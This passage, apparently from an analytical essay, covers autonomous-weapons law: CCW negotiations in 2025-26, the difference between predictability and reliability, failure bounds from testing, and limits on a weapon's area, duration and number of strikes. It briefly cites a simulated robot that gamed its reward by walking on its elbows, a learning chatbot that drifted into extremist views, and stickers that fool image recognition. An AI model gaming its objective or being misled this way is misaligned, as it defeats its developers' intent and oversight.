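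Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons. Sari suggests that they might now have to review equipment that could, but need not, contribute to an autonomous attack. Reviewers might also be unable to list every possible combination of such equipment in advance.

### Limits on targets, duration, area and engagements

The group agreed in its 2023 report that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The chair's rolling text turned this into a measure of human control. In the version of December 2025, paragraph 7 of the third part, Box III, listed five ways in which states "should" ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control, as the GGE on LAWS document shows:

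- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the scale of the operation.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
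- It stays within a defined perimeter, and people use it only against military objects.

The second measure defined scale as including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". For the commander's munition, those limits would be one type of radar, two hours, the search area and a single strike, because the munition destroys itself on impact. A reusable drone with four missiles would also need a limit on how many strikes it may make before someone gives a new order.

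The draft left the size of these limits to the user, but their purpose was to let people still anticipate and control the effects. This purpose matches the argument from foresight. But "should" made the measures recommendations and "inter alia" made the list open-ended, so a state could have accepted the paragraph and still argued that it achieved control by other means.

A separate paragraph, worded as a prohibition, ruled out the use of any such weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" in the circumstances. A user who ignored the recommended limits would break this rule only if she could no longer foresee or limit the effects.

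By July 2026, when the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report, the list had shrunk to four measures. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states not to lose any more detail. It also regretted that the draft no longer limited these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can change their status before the weapon strikes. The ICRC wanted this restriction back, along with a ban on weapons that target people.

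The chair revised the draft again on 3 September, during the last session. According to the United Nations transcript, he split one of the control measures in two because several delegations thought its opening words contained the main point. He kept the rest as a separate measure and called it essential for many delegations. The measure he split was probably the one on limits, since its December version began with anticipating and controlling effects and then listed the limits. On the same day he deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transferring unlawful systems. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

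### The demand for predictable systems

The chair's team removed the requirement that systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable from the December 2025 draft. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that observers noticed the omission at an online consultation on 28 January 2026. The draft still recommended that states use testing and training to ensure that people understood a system's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects.

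The predictability requirement returned in the July 2026 draft as paragraph 39(c). The ICRC's summary of that draft refers to systems whose functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets are "adequately predictable and reliable". By 2 September, when delegations discussed the clause, the chair had suggested further changes, and the clause was numbered 40(c) and no longer included the word "adequately".

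France proposed restoring "adequately" or "sufficiently" to the clause, and Australia, Singapore and Japan supported it. The automatic United Nations transcript records their reasons. Australia said that the terms have separate technical meanings and that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure that its effects comply with IHL. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability the clause required.

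With the qualifier "adequately", a reviewer would have had to establish only that the remaining uncertainty was small enough for a commander to judge an attack, much as Boulanin and colleagues ask for reasonable certainty. Without it, a state could argue that one unexpected test result showed a weapon to be unpredictable, a standard no complex weapon could meet. But "adequately" sets no numerical threshold, so two states could test the same munition, get the same results and disagree about whether it was predictable enough.

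Britain also wanted "sufficiently", but it objected to "traceable". Its delegate said that none of these terms has a distinct legal meaning, and that other delegations might misread "traceable" as meaning that a strike can be traced back to an accountable person, as in the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. In technical documents, she said, it usually means that people can reconstruct a system's development, its data and the logic that led to an output. Britain considered this so close to explainability that the text could refer to explainability alone.

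The two ideas are related, but an investigator needs them for different purposes. If the munition dives at a civilian weather radar, a log of its sensor readings lets an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it may not show why the software treated the signal as hostile. An explanation of the software is of little use without those readings.

Ukraine, which is fighting a war with many drones, supported predictability and reliability as common sense, arguing that any responsible user or commander would want both. Peru and Spain wanted to keep all the terms, and Panama wanted to keep the clause as the chair had drafted it. Critics argued that the terms do not correspond to existing obligations under IHL.

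Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security answered that objection in a joint statement. They accepted that no IHL treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that the rules on precautions and proportionality presuppose it. They also agreed that the terms were vague, and proposed moving their substance into other paragraphs. The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects already covered predictability, they said, and the paragraphs on testing and bias covered reliability. The rest of the text covered traceability least, so they proposed a new sentence asking states to keep operational logs.

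At first the chair kept the disputed terms, and in his revision of 3 September he added wording on what they meant in this context. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of IHL, but said the paragraph was very important to many others.

### What the group adopted

The attempt failed during the last day and a half. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The group also removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for weakening widely supported provisions, but does not say which state insisted on each deletion.

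Part of the idea survived in other words. When the chair presented the report to the preparatory meeting for the review conference, he described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a system in different circumstances, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Unlike the deleted clause, which concerned how a weapon behaves, this requirement concerns what people know about it. A commander who understands that her munition reacts erratically to rain would meet the requirement, and only another rule could keep her from using the munition in wet weather.

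Paragraph 32 of the July draft contained a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. A few hours before the adoption, Turkey still counted this paragraph among the provisions worded as obligations, so the ban probably remained in the adopted text. The underlying duty exists in any case, because the ban applies what international humanitarian law already requires.

What happened to the measure limiting target types, duration, area and engagements is less certain. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and human judgement and includes "relevant measures". Human Rights Watch does not list these limits among the deletions. Both accounts are consistent with the measure surviving in some form, but neither gives its final wording. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, complained in Reuters'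 *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that delegations had substantially diluted the text in the last hours. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that the wording of December, July or 3 September is the agreed rule.

Even the exact wording would not bind any state. Reuters described the text as non-binding and reported that the United States had sought flexibility in it, including on human judgement. Some sentences use "must", but the Turkish delegation stated for the record that it read them as referring only to obligations each state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it did not want its consent to count as evidence that the rules in the report are customary law. It also stated that one of the control measures allows autonomous functions within mission parameters a person has already authorised.

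An adviser can still cite the report to argue that a proposed use falls outside common expectations, because it shows what no participating state was prepared to block. Departing from the report does not by itself make a use unlawful, so an adviser would need to base that conclusion on IHL.

### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the nature of that instrument (United Nations, 2025). The group could not itself decide what would happen to its text, so its report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on the group's future work.

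By then, support for a treaty had grown. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the CCW. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 parties. By either count, a majority of the CCW's 128 parties supported negotiations, but under the consensus rule a single objecting party could block them.

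States were already far apart at the preparatory meeting. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that attacks cause. Austria replied that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve any of the remaining disputes, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. China hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain wanted a process within the CCW that preserved the consensus and drew on legal, military and technical expertise.

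In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations also urged states to set a one-year deadline for negotiating a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of Saturday 21 November. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

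The new mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes further than the previous mandate, which was only to develop elements of an instrument. But the result could still be a political declaration or a set of guidelines, and states that prefer national rules can still block anything stronger.

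Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the decision fell short of Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, and again asked for the prohibitions and restrictions it had recommended in 2021.

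The ICRC also pointed to a resolution that the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, had approved in October, in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument. Russia and the United States could not block the resolution because the committee decides by vote. The expert group in Geneva still needs consensus, so it could not agree on a binding limit on a weapon's area, duration or behaviour if either country objected.

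## Judging whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable

The expert group deleted the word "predictable" from its final report, but a commander must still foresee what her weapon will do before she can lawfully launch it. Someone therefore has to judge beforehand, from the weapon's design and test results, how well she can foresee its behaviour. This is hard, partly because people discussing these weapons often confuse predictability with reliability or explainability.

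### Predictability, reliability and explainability

Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs its intended function without failure. Wallach (2016) writes in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that reliability has traditionally been the standard for judging weapons. Predictability is how well the people responsible can foresee what the weapon will do, and what effects it will have, in the conditions where it is used. Explainability is how well people can understand why the weapon produced a given output.

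A weapon can be reliable without being predictable. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it. Whoever lays the mine still does not know who or what will set it off, or when. Similarly, the commander's loitering munition may detect every matching signal and still dive at a radar she did not know about.

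A weapon can also be predictable without being reliable. Suppose a ship launches radar-seeking munitions, and one in five has a faulty motor and drops into the sea just after launch. The commander can foresee that each munition will either fall into the sea or attack a radar. If the only radar in range stands on an uninhabited rock, neither outcome endangers civilians.

Explainability is also different from predictability, and a weapon can have either one without the other. If the munition dives at a civilian weather radar whose signal resembles the stored pattern, an engineer may be able to explain the strike fully from the sensor log, although nobody foresaw it. An image-recognition program might tell warships from fishing boats in thousands of trials over one stretch of sea, so that its users know what to expect there, even though nobody can say which features of the images it relies on.

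Users of that program have little reason to expect it to work well elsewhere, because they do not know what it relies on and so cannot tell which changes in the images would alter its output. Article 36 describes this kind of opacity as a barrier to a user's understanding, and so to predictable outcomes. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its results. Tests can show that a program distinguishes lawful targets in the conditions tested. An explanation would help a reviewer decide how far beyond those conditions the results hold.

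### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI, distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether a system performs as it has before, for instance in testing. Operational predictability concerns whether people can foresee its actions in a particular setting.

Suppose the munition finds and hits the right type of radar in 97 of 100 test flights, and does about as well in the next hundred. Its technical predictability is high, but if the commander sends it over a coast with an unknown number of radars, she still cannot say which one it will strike or what is nearby. She can foresee almost everything about the strike except its exact time if she sends it over an island where reconnaissance has found one radar and no other transmitters.

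Operational predictability also depends on the user. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises the institute's finding that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, because it varies with the surroundings and with people's capacity to understand the system. A crew that has trained with the munition for two years may expect behaviour that would surprise a crew that received it last week. A manufacturer can therefore vouch for technical predictability at most, and the armed force has to assess operational predictability for each kind of use.

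### Environments unlike the training data

According to the ICRC, the autonomous weapons in service in 2019 generally followed simple rules. An air-defence gun, for example, fires if an incoming object's speed and path fall within set ranges, and anyone with access to the program can look up those ranges. A machine-learning system instead uses a model trained on examples. When its input is unlike those examples, its developers have no written rule they can use to predict its response.

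Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, measured this effect in software that searches drone images for missing people. They trained three detectors of different designs on two public image collections, both shot in calm, clear daylight. They then altered the test images to imitate nine effects, including smoke, dust, rain and low light, each at three levels of severity. With the unaltered images, this made 28 conditions for each detector on each collection, or 168 in all. A detector reports a person only when its confidence score exceeds a threshold. They set that threshold on clear images and never readjusted it, because a team in the field could not do so either.

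On one of the collections, simulated rain reduced the detectors' recall (the share of people they find) by at most 11 per cent. When the simulated light fell to about 1/22 of its original level, equivalent to a dim dusk, recall fell to zero for all three detectors on both collections. In a check on 300 real night-time drone images, the software found 2 of 759 people.

A tester also could not have inferred a detector's performance in one condition from its performance in another that looked similar. At the highest severity, the smoke and dust images had nearly the same contrast, but one detector found 39 per cent of the people in smoke and 6 per cent in dust.

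These failures are also hard to notice, because the software's output is the same when it misses people as when nobody is there. Suppose the commander's munition carried a camera and a program that called off the attack if it detected people near the radar. At dusk, the program might detect nobody beside a crowded building, and she would still be relying on it to stop the attack.

The study is limited as evidence about weapons. High-school students wrote the paper, which is a preprint. They tested civilian detectors trained on daylight images, whereas a military system might use thermal cameras or be trained on night images. Recall also leaves out false matches, the kind of error that would make a weapon attack a tractor instead of a tank. The percentages therefore do not carry over to any weapon, but the experiment shows how completely software can fail under a condition missing from its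 training.

The gap between test conditions and conditions of use is common in neighbouring fields. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that developers build and evaluate most drone-spotting camera systems in clear air, although the systems also have to work in fog. Fighting makes the gap harder to close because it obstructs the collection of realistic data, as UNIDIR pointed out when it released Holland Michel's later report on data problems in autonomous systems.

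### Learning after deployment

Developers of civilian machine-learning systems usually stop training before release, because a system that keeps learning in use makes more errors. The ICRC cites a chatbot that kept learning from its users and soon began to express extremist views. A munition that adjusted its own target profile in flight would gradually diverge from the version its testers examined. Two munitions from the same batch could behave differently after searching different areas.

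A weapon can behave unexpectedly even if it stops learning before launch. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score its developers define. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose developers rewarded it for walking with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. It flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The developers could see this in the simulation and correct the score, but a weapon's developers could correct a similar mistake only if it showed up in their tests.

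### Many systems acting together

Spazian and colleagues warn that interactions among systems can create feedback loops that none of the systems would produce alone. For example, two munitions might share their readings, each programmed to lower its threshold for attack when the other reports a possible radar. If one reports a faint signal, the other lowers its threshold, counts an equally faint signal as a match and reports that. The first then lowers its own threshold and attacks. Neither munition would have attacked alone, so testing them separately would not reveal the fault.

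A group of 100 drones contains 4,950 pairs that could interact. There are also larger combinations to consider, as well as the enemy's autonomous systems, which testers cannot access. Backup systems do not always help because, according to Spazian and colleagues, they can add complexity.

### Deception by the enemy

Researchers have put small stickers on a stop sign and made the image recognition used in self-driving cars mistake it for a speed-limit sign. The ICRC observes that most people on a city street are not trying to fool the cars, but an armed force has to assume that its enemy is constantly trying to fool its weapons.

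An enemy could deceive the commander's munition with a cheap transmitter that imitates the radar. If the transmitter stands in an empty field, the commander wastes a munition, but if it stands beside an apartment block, the munition may perform exactly as it did in testing and still kill civilians. The enemy would be breaking the law by using the civilians as a shield, but the commander would still have a duty to take precautions against a trick she could have expected.

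### Defining the conditions of use and testing in them

An assessment begins with a description of how the armed force intends to use the weapon. For the munition, this would cover the type of radar, the terrain, the weather and light, the civilian transmitters likely to be in the area, the enemy's known decoys and jammers, the software version and the training of the crew. The assessment should also define failure and count each type of failure separately, because a munition that drops into the sea raises different legal questions from one that dives at a weather radar.

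Testers then try the weapon in these conditions, usually with a mixture of physical trials and computer simulations. They can never test everything, and according to the ICRC they cannot even know what percentage of the system's possible outputs they have tested. Rare situations are especially hard to test. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, may need millions or billions of kilometres of driving to encounter enough of them.

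Live trials are expensive because each strike uses up a munition, so testers can afford many more trials in simulation. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025), for example, provides simulated aerial images under six kinds of weather, so that testers can change the weather while keeping the type of scene constant. But a simulation contains only the situations its builders thought to include, and someone has to check it against reality. Testers could also carry a munition's sensor and software on an ordinary aircraft and record what the munition would have attacked. This would give them many trials per flight but leave the munition's dive untested.

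Part of the testing should be adversarial. A team that plays the enemy, knows how the sensor works and tries to fool it will find weaknesses that randomly chosen test flights are likely to miss.

### What a run of clean trials can establish

Suppose the munition passes *n* trials without a failure. If every trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Had the true rate been any higher, a clean run would have been even less likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

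*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent, so the testers can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. A munition that fails once in a thousand trials has a 74 per cent chance of the same clean record, so the testers cannot use that record to tell it from one that fails once in a million. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

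The trials must also be independent. If the testers fly ten times at each of 30 sites, and the result depends almost entirely on the site, the 300 flights provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials would. The bound is then about 10 per cent.

Even a true failure rate of 1 per cent may be far too high. If each trial represents one encounter with a civilian transmitter, and the munition passes 50 of them in a flight, the chance that it attacks at least one is about 40 per cent. The user can reduce the number of encounters by limiting the area and duration of the search.

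### Why the bound lapses when conditions change

The calculation limits the failure rate only in the conditions that the testers sampled. After three hundred daylight trials without a failure, the failure rate at night could still be anything up to 100 per cent. The detectors in *AegisBench* came close to that extreme.

Suppose trials have shown that a weapon fails in at most 1 per cent of daylight missions, but one mission in ten takes place at night and nobody has tested the weapon in darkness. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9 per cent. More daylight trials could not bring it below 10 per cent. Another 300 trials without a failure, this time at night, would lower the bound for night missions to 1 per cent as well. Testers therefore gain much more from trying a new condition than from repeating an old one.

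But the number of conditions grows quickly. Four kinds of terrain, three of weather, two of light and five enemy countermeasures make 120 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 36,000 trials. Testers can reduce this number if they understand the weapon well enough to rule out some effects. For example, darkness does not prevent a sensor from receiving radar signals. If they cannot rule out enough effects, the armed force can restrict the weapon to fewer conditions.

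Deception also undermines the calculation, because the enemy chooses the weapon's inputs instead of leaving them to chance. Once the enemy finds a decoy that works, it can use it every time. The failure rate may then rise suddenly from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, even if the weapon and the weather stay the same.

In the UNIDIR release, Holland Michel described the failures of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", but "unforeseeable" seems too strong for many of them. A reviewer can foresee that cameras may fail in the dark and that enemies will use decoys, even if she cannot say when or how often. It is harder for her to foresee faults that no tester thought to look for, and she can learn little from a confidence bound about those that arise outside the tested conditions.

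### The legal review

A review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances", as UNIDIR quotes the article. The reviewer therefore needs to know which circumstances the tests covered.

She might approve the munition only for use against one type of radar, in areas where a survey has found no similar civilian transmitters, and with the software version the testers used. If the armed force wants to use it over a port full of merchant ships with their own radars, it has to give her evidence from such places. According to the ICRC, the limits of testing make it difficult to ensure that an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully, especially if it relies on machine learning.

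Spazian and colleagues note that it may be impossible to hold people legally responsible for a technical fault that nobody could specifically have anticipated. Yet because everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, people might still have a reason to anticipate harm. The upper bound helps solve part of this problem in practice, because a commander can include a 1 per cent chance of a wrong strike in the civilian harm she expects, even if no engineer can tell her what would cause it.

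The review cannot replace her judgement, because a lawyer who approved the munition two years earlier could not have known what would be beside a radar today.

### Repeating the assessment after a modification

Article 36 covers a "new" weapon but does not specify how much change makes an old weapon new. With machine learning, a small update can have large effects. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tried to repair their detectors by training them further on moderately dark images. Recall at the darkest level rose by 6 to 19 percentage points. But the extra training worsened performance in other conditions, by an amount that depended on the type of detector, and the improvement did not carry over to real night images.

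Testers who checked only the repaired fault would have missed the new ones. After such an update, they need to repeat the earlier tests, because the 300 clean trials were run on software that the weapon no longer uses. A change to a rule-based program may require less work if engineers can show that it does not affect target selection. Even if the software stays the same, the weapon needs another assessment when it is given a new sensor, sent to a new theatre of war or faced with a new enemy decoy.

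In wartime, an army that updates its software every week to defeat new decoys cannot run 30,000 trials on each version. It could replay recorded sensor data through the new version and add a few live trials, but that evidence would support a much weaker claim. The reviewer should then narrow the permitted uses, or the army should update less often.

### The lack of an agreed threshold

One objection to requiring predictability is that nobody has agreed how much is enough. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, a press release about Holland Michel's study, acknowledged that it was unclear how to measure or enforce such a threshold, and the expert group's debate over the phrase "adequately predictable" produced no number. The ICRC illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose software labels an object "94% pedestrian". Should the figure have to be 99.9 per cent? The figure is also only the software's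 own score. To find out how often objects with that score are pedestrians, testers would have to collect many of them and count.

No single limit on the error rate would suit every weapon and place, and the proportionality rule has no numerical limit either. But a reviewer can work out what a given rate implies for a particular use. If an army plans 1,000 flights and each passes ten civilian transmitters, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means about one wrong strike in the whole campaign. Whoever approves the weapon can then decide whether that is acceptable.

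The objection remains strong against predictability as an international rule, because states rarely have reason to share their test results with each other. Strict standards exist for simpler autonomous systems such as aircraft autopilots, but the ICRC noted in 2019 that these standards did not yet extend to systems as complex as self-driving cars.

### A weapon that the enemy can predict

Military officers may also worry that a weapon predictable to its user will be predictable to the enemy. If the enemy knows that the munition attacks only one type of radar, it can switch those radars off when munitions are overhead, or set out decoys.

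The commander and the enemy do not have the same information, however. The commander knows the stored signal, the search area and the time of launch, and she can keep all three secret. She can also randomise the munition's route without changing what it may attack. This can surprise the enemy without making the munition less predictable to her, as long as every possible route stays within an area she has assessed. She gains nothing if the munition also chooses its targets in ways she cannot predict.

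An enemy that recovers an unexploded munition or watches enough strikes may work out the weapon's target profile. It can then lead the munition towards places the commander did not expect, which makes the weapon less predictable to her. Reviewers should therefore assume that the enemy will eventually learn the profile, and test how the weapon behaves against someone who knows it. An armed force may lose some military advantage by using only weapons it can predict, but this does not change its legal duties.

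### Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had a public dispute over the reliability of AI in weapons with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. During negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using its models in autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The department rejected any limits set by a private contractor.

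Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. He thought such weapons might prove critical for national defence and did not object to them in principle, but he argued that they could not exercise the judgement of trained soldiers and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

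According to Amodei, the department would contract only with AI companies that agreed to "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply-chain risk. The department responded that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports. In court, the government said it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms, not because of the company's views on safety. It also said the restrictions could leave the department unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations.

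Anthropic feared that a weapon running on its model would make mistakes, while the government feared that the model would refuse a task in the middle of an operation. A commander needs to be able to foresee either kind of failure. The government's reported arguments mainly concern who may decide how the military uses the software, and they include no evidence that it is reliable enough. Amodei's statement includes no test results either, so a reviewer could not derive a failure rate from it, but it deserves some weight because the company risked losing business by admitting a weakness in its own product.

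The courts reached different results under different procurement rules. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case over another designation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the label depended on what Anthropic did, not why, and that the department had reasonably feared that the company might alter Claude to block authorised tasks. The ruling let the department continue removing Claude from its systems, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. The appeals court did not have to decide whether frontier AI is reliable enough for a fully autonomous weapon.

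## Setting limits on area, duration and number of attacks

Even if a commander knows from tests how often a munition mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, she does not know how many civilian vehicles it will pass. That number depends on where the munition flies and for how long, and she can decide both before launch. In 2016 the ICRC described a weapon's freedom of action in time and space as a matter of degree. Many missiles and torpedoes search only the area of land or sea they are fired into. Loitering munitions have more freedom and therefore, in the ICRC's view, more autonomy.

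### What each limit does for the commander

A limit on area restricts what the weapon can encounter. A staff officer can survey twenty square kilometres and mark the roads, farms and transmitters in them, but nobody can list everything in a whole country that might match a target profile. Boulanin and colleagues suggest adding a no-strike list of buildings such as schools and hospitals, and of areas where civilians are likely to be. The boundary has to apply to the targets as well as the munition, because a munition circling just inside the line could detect and strike something well beyond it.

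Limiting the duration of an attack limits how old the commander's information can become. According to the ICRC, those responsible for an attack need timely information, which they must collect and analyse up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. If a weapon is launched at four in the morning, that information may still be accurate ten minutes later, but after six hours the shops will have opened and people will be on the roads.

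A limit on the number of engagements caps the worst harm the commander has to weigh, although it gives her no new information about the area. It also forces a new decision after each strike, when the target's surroundings have changed. After a strike on a vehicle, for example, other drivers may have left the road, and neighbours may be running towards the wreck.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that a weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, tighter limits on where it can be used, fail-safe mechanisms and more control over its surroundings.

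### How exposure grows

Consider a munition that hunts a type of armoured vehicle instead of a radar. The following figures are invented:

- The munition flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 1 km wide, without covering the same ground twice.
- There are 2 civilian vehicles in each square kilometre.
- The munition wrongly matches each civilian vehicle with a probability of 0.001, independently of the others.

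| | Half an hour | Six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ground scanned | 50 km² | 600 km² |
| Civilian vehicles met | 100 | 1,200 |
| Expected wrong matches | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one wrong match | about 10% | about 70% |

The last row comes from the formula 1 − 0.999^*n*, where *n* is the number of civilian vehicles the munition encounters. If the munition can strike only once, the result is also the chance of a wrongful strike, ignoring the possibility that it hits a valid target first.

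Finding a valid target would end the search. If the munition came across one once an hour on average and always recognised it, the chance of a wrongful strike would be about 7.5 per cent in half an hour and 17 per cent in six hours. The 70 per cent figure therefore applies to a search over ground that the enemy has left or never occupied. A munition is also likely to fly longest over such ground. A commander who extends the flight because the munition has found nothing adds to the risk to civilians when she has less reason to expect a lawful strike.

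The cap on engagements matters more on long flights. A munition with one warhead can make at most one wrongful strike. Again ignoring valid targets, a reusable drone with four missiles and the same error rate has about a 0.5 per cent chance of making two or more wrongful strikes in half an hour, and a 34 per cent chance in six hours.

A commander who limits each weapon also has to count the engagements that all her weapons could make together. Twelve munitions that each fly for half an hour over separate ground encounter 1,200 vehicles in total, as many as one munition that flies for six hours, and they could make twelve wrongful strikes.

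A small area does not always make up for a long flight. Suppose a commander confines one munition to 50 square kilometres for six hours, and it passes over the same 100 vehicles twelve times. If its errors depend on a vehicle's shape, it will misidentify a given vehicle on every pass or on none, and the chance of a wrongful strike stays near 10 per cent, as it would be for a single pass. If its errors come from glare or the angle of view, each pass is a new opportunity for error, and the chance approaches 70 per cent. The commander needs to know why the munition makes mistakes before she can rely on the small area.

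### How information ages

Now suppose that troops have cleared an area, so that no civilians are in it when they last check. Civilians then enter at random times, at an average rate of 0.1 arrivals an hour. The chance that the area is no longer clear after *t* hours is

1 − e^(−0.1*t*),

or about 5 per cent after half an hour and 45 per cent after six hours.

The period in which someone could enter the area undetected starts at the last check, which may be well before launch. If a reconnaissance drone last observed the area two hours before launch, the chance that someone has arrived by the end of a half-hour flight is about 22 per cent. A timer that starts at launch does not count those two hours.

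The commander can also use the formula to calculate how long her information remains good enough. If she accepts a risk *q* and civilians arrive at an average rate *r*, the longest time she can allow is −ln(1 − *q*)/*r*. For a risk of 5 per cent and 0.1 arrivals an hour, that is 31 minutes. At the same risk, she has three minutes if one civilian arrives every hour, which is barely enough time to launch, and about five hours if one arrives every hundred hours.

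### What the calculations leave out

The most serious weakness of both calculations is that they treat events as independent. Suppose the munition makes no mistakes on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth, in low evening sun, it mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a target. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but the chance of a wrongful strike on a six-hour flight falls from about 70 per cent to about 10, because all the errors fall on the bad days.

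That is less reassuring if the army launches twelve munitions on the same evening. If their errors were independent, half an hour's flight by each would cause about one wrongful strike in total, but in low sun it would cause seven or eight. A commander who looked only at the average error rate would not expect the higher number.

Civilians also arrive in groups. A family enters an area together, and if shelling drives a village onto the road, several hundred people may arrive within an hour. An average arrival rate from a quiet week would then be useless. The fighting that brings the munition to the area may also be why people are moving.

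The calculation leaves out other factors. Vehicles keep to roads instead of spreading evenly over the ground. A wrongful strike may kill one driver or everyone on a bus, and a strike on a valid target can also kill civilians nearby. An enemy may set out decoys or drive among civilian traffic. The commander also needs an error rate and an arrival rate, and in a war she may have little more than a guess at either.

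The direction of the results is more certain than their size. With the same munition in the same conditions, a longer flight over more ground can only add opportunities for error. How many it adds depends on details of the weapon and the place that no general formula includes.

### Enforcing the limits

A limit stated only in an order does not restrain a weapon after launch. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish constraints that engineers build into a weapon from those that users apply directly, for instance by fixing the weapon in place, steering it by remote control, or switching it off remotely after a set time. Designers have to make the built-in constraints adjustable so that users can set them for a particular attack.

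To enforce a perimeter, the weapon's computer compares the weapon's position with stored coordinates. This works only if someone has entered the right coordinates and the computer has an accurate position. At 100 km/h, a weapon whose position reading is ten seconds out of date may be nearly 300 metres from where the computer places it. The weapon also needs room to turn. The crew can allow for the error and the turn by drawing the perimeter some distance inside the area they have assessed. Enemy interference with satellite positioning can cause much larger errors.

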